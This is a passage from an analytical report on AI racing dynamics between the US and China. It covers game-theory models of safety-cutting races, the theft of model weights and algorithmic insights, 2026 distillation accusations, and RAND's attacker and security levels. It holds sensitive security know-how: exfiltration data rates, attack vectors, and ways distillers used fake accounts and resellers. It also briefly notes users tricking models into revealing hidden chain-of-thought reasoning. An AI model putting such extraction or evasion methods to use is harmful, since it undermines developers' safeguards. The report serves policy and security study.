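A secret programme is possible, as the Manhattan Project showed, but it would need a great many chips and large data centres, which are difficult to hide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. American technology shares fell sharply after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", but later analysis suggested that anyone could have predicted the model's performance by extending existing trends. The available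 evidence that China might race is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is already racing.

### How racing makes disaster more likely

People usually worry that a race will lead everyone in it to neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

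A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. With half the enmity, it can choose a safety level of 0.6.

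The risk also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
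| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or just make a victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, and two teams are fairly unlikely to both have low capability. But when teams know each other's capabilities, even very capable ones take big risks if they are nearly tied.

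More information sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is only 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know just their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's. So Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keeping it private otherwise. They note, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

The useful result is that a close race can make even a team that fully understands the danger act recklessly. The percentages are not forecasts, because a real team doesn't know how much risk it is taking, some precautions take almost no time, and researchers disagree about how dangerous a careless project would be.

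### Adding luck

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is how "decisive" the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. At m = 1 a state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 percent of the time, and at m = 6 it wins 95 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

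More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race. The role of luck also affects whether information makes a race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, they can learn that they are far apart and both relax, or that they are close and both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from cutting corners outweighs the benefit from relaxing only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, states are safer seeing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own when m is below about 6.

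Learning how far along a rival is can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4, but the United States still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information earlier might have slowed that build-up. In the satellite race, information sped up the American effort. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then realised they were behind, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later.

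It is unclear how decisive a race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one, because researchers then have a good idea of what extra effort will achieve. This condition fits AI companies that improve their models largely by refining and enlarging existing ones. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the first state to finish as the winner, and reaching AGI a few months early may not bring a lasting advantage.

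In another version of the model, the loser can cause a disaster too. This makes both states less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the outcome depends partly on the other's. If there is full enmity and both states contribute equally to the danger, each state's chosen safety level can fall by half. The version in which the loser can cause a disaster probably fits AI better, since a state that comes second would still have a powerful model it could lose control of.

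### What spying would do to a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues name espionage as one way that capabilities become known to everyone. But spying on a rival's progress affects a race differently from stealing the rival's work.

A spy's report on a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. A spy with good access to the German programme might have removed much of the Americans' reason to hurry. If a spy had instead reported that the Germans were six months from a bomb, the Americans would have hurried even more.

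Theft also narrows the gap between the leader and its rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a rival's theft cuts the lead to 0.2 and both sides know it, the leader drops its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The leader still wins, but everyone, including the thief, is much less safe.

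If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it keeps its safety level at 0.8. The thief can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, so the chance of disaster is about 40 percent. This is less dangerous than a theft that everyone knows about, but the victim loses the race. A leader that suspects a theft may also lower its safety level, even if none occurred. Good security would therefore make a race safer by preserving the lead and giving the leader reason to believe it is still ahead.

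*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Theft could help it catch up, and so use the technology, sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between very hostile ones, since a state that expects to lose badly to a rival it hates has little reason to be careful.

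### Whether racing is the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to ask whether racing serves a state's own interest. Each of two states chooses to race or hold back, and higher numbers are better for that state. They start with numbers that an advocate of racing might choose, then change them three times.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
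|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Racing alone brings less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared restraint brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

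Lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, makes the outcome worse but doesn't change either state's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage, and say that racing "is no longer the dominant strategy". Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, both choices give 3, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. A state facing these numbers should therefore race if it sees any chance that its rival will.

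Only the last change gives a state a positive reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of shared restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the dangers. This makes the game a stag hunt, where each side does best by doing what the other does. If p is the chance that the rival races, holding back gives 5(1 − p) on average and racing gives 3(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below two-thirds. If shared restraint were worth only 3.5, p would have to be below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but shared restraint does have to be worth more than racing alone for holding back to be the better choice. Someone who accepts everything they say about the dangers of a race can still conclude that America should race if they doubt that China would keep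 an agreement.

In a footnote, they mention another way to reverse the conclusion, but they leave it out of the tables. A catastrophe such as human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, in which case a mutual race could be worth less than 0, say −1. With that value in the third version, holding back becomes the weakly dominant choice, because 0 is better than −1. But a rival racing alone might also cause a catastrophe, so the 0 for the state that held back would have to fall as well. The case for holding back therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If one reckless project is nearly as dangerous as two, a state gains little by staying out.

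### Whether talk of a race creates one

The tables treat the rival's choice as given, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each state influences the other's choice. By racing, a state signals to its rival that restraint won't last and that losing may mean subjugation. This gives the rival good reason to race, even if it had not planned to. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, although China is not obviously racing now. In the stag hunt, race talk does direct harm, because holding back makes sense only while p stays low.

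Talk of a race can do harm even if there is no race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and warned that both could encourage people to neglect safety. If voters believe China has a crash programme, companies and politicians can use that belief to argue against regulation, whether or not the programme exists.

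Some advocates accept that America might start the race but reply that it would win anyway. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* agrees that this is quite likely, since winning is easy when the other side isn't racing. But it argues that if the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, it must either use that time to stop China from catching up or let it catch up. Stopping China may mean confronting a nuclear power, while letting it catch up would leave the purpose of the race unclear.

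The more serious reply is that restraint is dangerous when the rival doesn't share it. In every version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, the worst result for a state is to hold back alone. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of that, but a government may worry about it without being certain. It may also doubt that speaking more softly would help. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report drawing on a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down are trying to contain China. State media choose which experts to quote, but if Chinese officials share this suspicion, they may see an American offer of restraint as a trick.

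Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a long lead gets some support from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But a random draw determines the lead in that model. A state that speeds up to widen its lead may cause its rival to speed up too, so that both move faster and the gap stays the same. The winner must also want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has said it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

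The tables assume that each state decides once, without seeing what the other does. In practice, the United States could hold back while watching China closely, and speed up if it found a crash programme. The risk depends on how soon it would notice and how quickly it could respond. A government with a two-year lead could discover the programme six months late and still have time to respond, but a six-month lead would be too short for that.

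## What can be taken: weights, algorithmic insights and a model's outputs

A state that wants to catch up without doing all the research itself can copy a foreign AI company's model, find out how the company built it, or train its own model on the outputs of the company's model. Copying the model means moving a huge file, the weights, out of a guarded data centre. The methods used to build it may fit into a short message, and the company sells the outputs to anyone with an account.

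| | Weights | Algorithmic insights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Servers in data centres | Code, documents, chats and people's heads | In the hands of every customer |
| Amount of data | Terabytes | From under a kilobyte to a few megabytes | Up to a terabyte or more, over millions of exchanges |
| What the taker gets | A working model | Better ways to build models | Material for training a weaker model |
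| What the taker still needs | Chips to run it | Chips, data and engineers | A model to train, and chips to train it |

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, names two more targets, training data and chip designs. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She thinks stolen chip designs are of limited use because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs nearly all the factories that could make the chips. Training data matters more here because a model's outputs can replace some of it.

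### A very large file

According to Toner, a leading model's weight file is several terabytes. A company can't lock the file away, because researchers run experiments on it and the servers that run the model for customers need copies. Some of those servers belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of a race to superintelligence, Romeo Dean (2025) assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading company could work with the weights in their daily research.

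The size of the weights file gives some protection. Dean assumes it is 2 terabytes. At one megabyte a second, about the rate of a high-definition video stream, moving the file would take 23 days. A thief who could move only 10 gigabytes a day without being noticed would need 200 days, and by then the company would probably have a better model. But at the full speed of a 10-gigabit connection, moving the file would take less than half an hour. The protection therefore depends on how much data can leave the building without raising an alarm. Dean counts a company as secure against an attacker if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that attacker from taking the weights within two months. To take 2 terabytes in that time, a thief would have to move an average of about 33 gigabytes a day.

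Some weight files are larger than 2 terabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot gives the model away, so nobody needs to steal it, but its size helps show how long it could take to steal a model this large. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would be 5.6 terabytes and take 65 days to transfer at one megabyte a second. At half a byte per weight, it would be 1.4 terabytes and take 16 days. The lower precision is realistic. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Moonshot had designed an earlier model to run that way, though he added that very low precision can make a model worse.

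Thefts of this size do happen. Toner told the senators that in spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. A supplier's files, though, are probably easier to reach than a frontier company's weights.

A thief who steals all of a model's weights avoids spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He can retrain the model for his own purposes and remove its safeguards, and the company can't cut off his access as it could a customer's. Half the weights are worth very little, because the model doesn't work without the rest.

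### Ideas that fit in a message

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Unlike a model's weights, an insight has no minimum size. Some insights concern the design and training of the original model. Others improve a model after its main training or make the finished model cheaper to run. Examples include the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers published both, but a company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret.

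According to Toner, a secret of this kind may fit in a few sentences or even one. It can be in a design document or a chat message, and everyone who works with it knows it. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, often to a competitor and sometimes to another country. Experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

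Dean supposes that the most valuable insights from a month of research fit into 10 kilobytes of plain text, and counts the loss of one kilobyte, about 170 English words, as a successful theft. He says that stealing secrets takes around a million times less data than stealing weights, "1KB vs. 2TB", but the ratio between those figures is two billion, since 2TB is 2 trillion bytes and 1KB is a thousand.

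Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some algorithmic insights, such as a complete system for training a model, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Forty thousand lines at 50 characters each come to 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of Dean's 2-terabyte weight file. Nobody could memorise that much code, but even a slow connection of 1 megabyte per second would carry it in two seconds. A company could not limit its traffic enough to stop a file of that size and still function.

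Outsiders can learn some insights by using the product. When a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, its competitors find out that the approach works, and may be able to work out the details. Other insights don't show in the model's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company can't assume its best ideas are the hardest to steal.

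### What the insights are worth

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so this year's methods let a company do with one data centre what took three last year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate of about sixfold a year.

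These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a theft would help a rival. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and a rival's methods are t years behind, stealing the leader's methods is like multiplying the rival's compute by gᵗ.

| How far behind the rival's methods are | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 times the compute | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
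| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put the value of the secrets much higher, at 10 to 100 times the compute. At the threefold rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four. At the sixfold rate, they take about 15 months and two and a half years, respectively. China doesn't appear to be that far behind. Just Security, an online national security journal, puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months, and part of that lag comes from China's shortage of chips. Stealing all the secrets at once would therefore be worth two or three times the compute to a typical Chinese company today.

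Aschenbrenner's range could still be right. If AI systems speed up research, seven months could bring as much progress as several years did at the old pace. Some ideas are also worth far more than average. And a spy who stays in place can keep passing on new insights, which is worth more than a single theft.

Better methods are especially useful to a country that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and a country under export controls can't easily keep up with that. Stolen methods could make up part of the difference. Public reports suggest that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute, partly because of algorithmic innovations. Stealing such innovations also saves the compute needed for the experiments that lead to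 them.

The other reason to value insights above weights is that they outlast any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before anyone published it. The technique would not have given the rival a model to run, but the rival could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on. Stolen weights give the thief one model, which immediately starts to go out of date, although an expert can study the weights to recover some of the methods used to make it.

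A stolen insight is worth much less to someone who can't train a leading model, so a criminal gang would gain more from the weights. China already has companies that train strong models, so over several years it would probably gain more from a steady supply of insights. But some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently or find something better.

### Learning from a rival's answers

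In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate the rest. This doesn't require breaking into anything. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

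Besides training on a teacher model's answers, developers use American models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student model's work, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Grading matters when the task is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student model has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language.

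A few good examples can have a large effect because later rounds of training reward a model for solving problems. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no reward and learns nothing from trying. Imitating a teacher's solutions may enable it to succeed sometimes, and it can then improve through its own practice.

The most useful output to copy is often the teacher model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. Many American companies hide this reasoning from customers to prevent copying, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Google found one attempt to extract such reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts.

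Toner points out that distillation can help a developer speed up or skip some of the stages of building a model, but can't be used to take a whole one. The developer also needs enough chips to train the student model and to run it afterwards.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary research

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common technique. Google uses it to make its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics use it often. AI companies mostly tolerate it as long as nobody is building a competitor. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A Chinese company that trains a commercial rival on Claude's answers is therefore breaking a contract, and the American companies classified the campaigns they found as contract violations.

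Calling distillation theft is harder to justify, at least when it uses answers that a company sells to any paying customer. The customer is allowed to have the answers, and the dispute is over what he may do with them. The charge is stronger when a company hides its model's reasoning and someone tricks the model into revealing it, because the company was clearly trying to keep a secret. Toner adds that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. A company that opens thousands of accounts under invented names commits a separate wrong by deceiving the seller, whatever it does with the answers.

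CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction at scale to develop AI models for a foreign adversary, or for anyone under such an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that used the same fake accounts to build the same sort of model for itself would break the same terms of service, but it wouldn't be an adversarial distiller. The definition is reasonable for a paper on national security, but it depends partly on who is doing the distilling, so calling something adversarial distillation doesn't settle whether it is theft.

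### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare and others reported. In April the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

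By June, Anthropic had added a much larger case. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collects the company's figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

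The counts cover different periods and include only what Anthropic found on its own service. DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for less than half a percent of the total.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation official. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named the companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. The companies reached the models through the model developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. Some resellers, called "transfer stations", hid where the requests came from. The companies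 also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The agencies went further than the companies had. They described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of their details seem inconsistent. They say DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models using a list of American models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. Those models could have helped with later versions, but not with the R1 that alarmed American investors. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets others build on it. The agencies may be right about the campaigns as a whole, but their lists mix apparent violations with what may be permitted use.

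China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that the ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. That claim is at least partly true, as *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes Western labs training models on the outputs of Chinese ones.

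The comparison leaves out the main complaint, which is about deception. Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to download and adapt, so an American company that learns from one usually doesn't need to deceive anybody. In Xinhua's report, the spokesperson defends the technique but doesn't address the charge about fake accounts. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they told American officials they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

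In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. It mainly examined American companies' growing use of Chinese models, but one of its five findings is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, the chairmen accuse Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, but they also relied on the September advisory, so their finding is only partly independent of it.

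### How much of China's progress it explains

American officials and others disagree about how important distillation is. One official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who does not defend the practice, also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

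The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is at the core of Chinese AI development. CNAS similarly argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to invest so much in something that didn't pay off. This is good evidence that distillation is worth what it costs. But it may cost very little compared with making the same data another way, so a company could sensibly do a lot of it even for a modest improvement.

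The amounts of data are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of R1's training, in which the model imitates good solutions. Even a third of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to a single order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" CNAS describes. The three companies also took unequal shares. At the average length that Lambert's estimate implies, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1. DeepSeek may well have taken more that Anthropic never detected, or taken more from other companies.

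Test scores don't settle the question. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. By SCSP's approximate reading, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024. If they began about then, they can explain only the last few months of the narrowing from 26 points to 3, but they may have begun earlier. After January 2025 the gap grew again while the campaigns continued, though it might have grown more without distillation.

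A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also considers the indirect evidence that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this difference, because skills in science and programming may be easier to copy. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies chose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

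Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay should be shorter than that if Moonshot's progress came mostly from training on the outputs of American models. The article's sources also expect the crackdown on distillation to do damage, so Moonshot probably needs both distillation and foreign computing power. Based on the public evidence, it seems most likely that distillation saves Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, but that most of their progress has other causes.

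Distillation can matter for security even if it explains little of the gap, because a narrow military system can be useful without matching the best American model. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patent applications, which found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had used the outputs of American models.

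### Why a locked data centre doesn't help

A company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose ground to distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the company sends to customers. At about four bytes per token, Lambert's estimate comes to between 0.6 and 1.6 terabytes of text, compared with 2 terabytes for Dean's weight file. An alarm for huge files leaving the network wouldn't detect this text, because it left in millions of separate pieces that looked like normal business.

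The company instead has to tell dishonest customers from honest ones, which can be difficult. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Stricter checks would catch more of these accounts but would also block some real customers. When a cloud provider sells the model, the company may not see the traffic at all. Amazon, for example, promises its customers that it won't share their questions and answers with the model's developer. If a distiller spreads requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the campaign.

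Blocking one company may not be enough either. Once a Chinese developer has trained a model on the answers of American models and published it, other developers can learn from the published model without contacting an American company.

A company can reliably keep a model's answers from rivals only by not selling them. Companies sometimes hold back a model they consider too dangerous to release, but they need customers to pay for their research, and distillers move quickly when a new model goes on sale. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. A model used only inside the company is much safer from distillation, and a rival that wanted it would have to steal the weights or learn enough about the methods to build its own.

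## Security levels: what it takes to stop each kind of attacker

A defence that stops a hobbyist hacker from stealing a frontier company's weights may barely slow a foreign intelligence agency. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) therefore places attackers on a scale from 1 to 5 and defences on a matching scale. Much later work on AI security uses these scales.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND calls its categories of attacker operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. The figures below are the upper end of each category.

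| | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | 1 capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
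| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The scale rates operations, so the same agency may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND thinks the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. If each operation uses the full budget for its level, 100 OC4 operations cost as much as one OC5 operation. A company therefore has to judge how badly a foreign state wants its model, as well as how good that state's hackers are.

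The budgets cover only the operation. A state that has spent decades getting into telephone networks can reuse that access at little extra cost, so even an OC4 operation may draw on equipment and knowledge worth far more than $10 million.

OC3 puts a disgruntled employee in the same category as ten professional hackers. The employee has much less money and skill but is already inside the company. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

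### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier companies and 6 government security specialists. It then listed 38 attack vectors (ways to get closer to the weights) in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, take over an employee's login, break the system that controls access, or find a way around it. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, intercept signals and get into supposedly isolated networks, or enter a building to reach the equipment. They can also compromise a supplier, bribe or threaten an employee, or plant one of their own.

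The experts rated how likely an operation of each size was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic security. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND combined their answers into a rough average and disregarded any claim that known cases contradicted. It then placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers could use the vector that the defence counters. Attackers below OC4 probably could not use eight of the vectors, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered those vectors.

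The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. At the top of the scale, some thought the third level of defence would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security specialists said that most of the big state operations they knew about had never become public. If so, studying only public cases would make states look less capable than they are. But outsiders can't check what the specialists know, so the top of the scale is less reliable than the bottom.

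### What a level promises

Systems at security levels SL1 to SL5 should stop attackers in the category of the same number, OC1 to OC5. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The added caution is reasonable, since American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme have both suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

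A system that stops most operations can still be breached if an attacker keeps trying. If it stops 95 percent of operations and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. In practice, both sides learn from each attempt, so the attacker's odds could rise or fall.

RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not as a certification standard. The levels don't indicate how much protection a given model needs. They also cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still be open to sabotage. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A very secure network does little to protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a less secure server.

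RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to spy on it or send people into its buildings would find it much harder to protect itself.

### From SL2 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are some of the main additions.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | On servers only, with a log of sensitive uses | Fewer people, using software that makes copying hard | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces | Supervision for everyone |
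| Data leaving | Encryption in transit | Alarms for unusual activity | A hardware limit on the rate | A completely isolated network |
| Suppliers | Security reviews | Security to match the company's own | Audits of all hardware | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Staff | Regular security training | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests | Protection for key people |
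| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two | Four | Eight |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good security practices without gaps. It isn't meant to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

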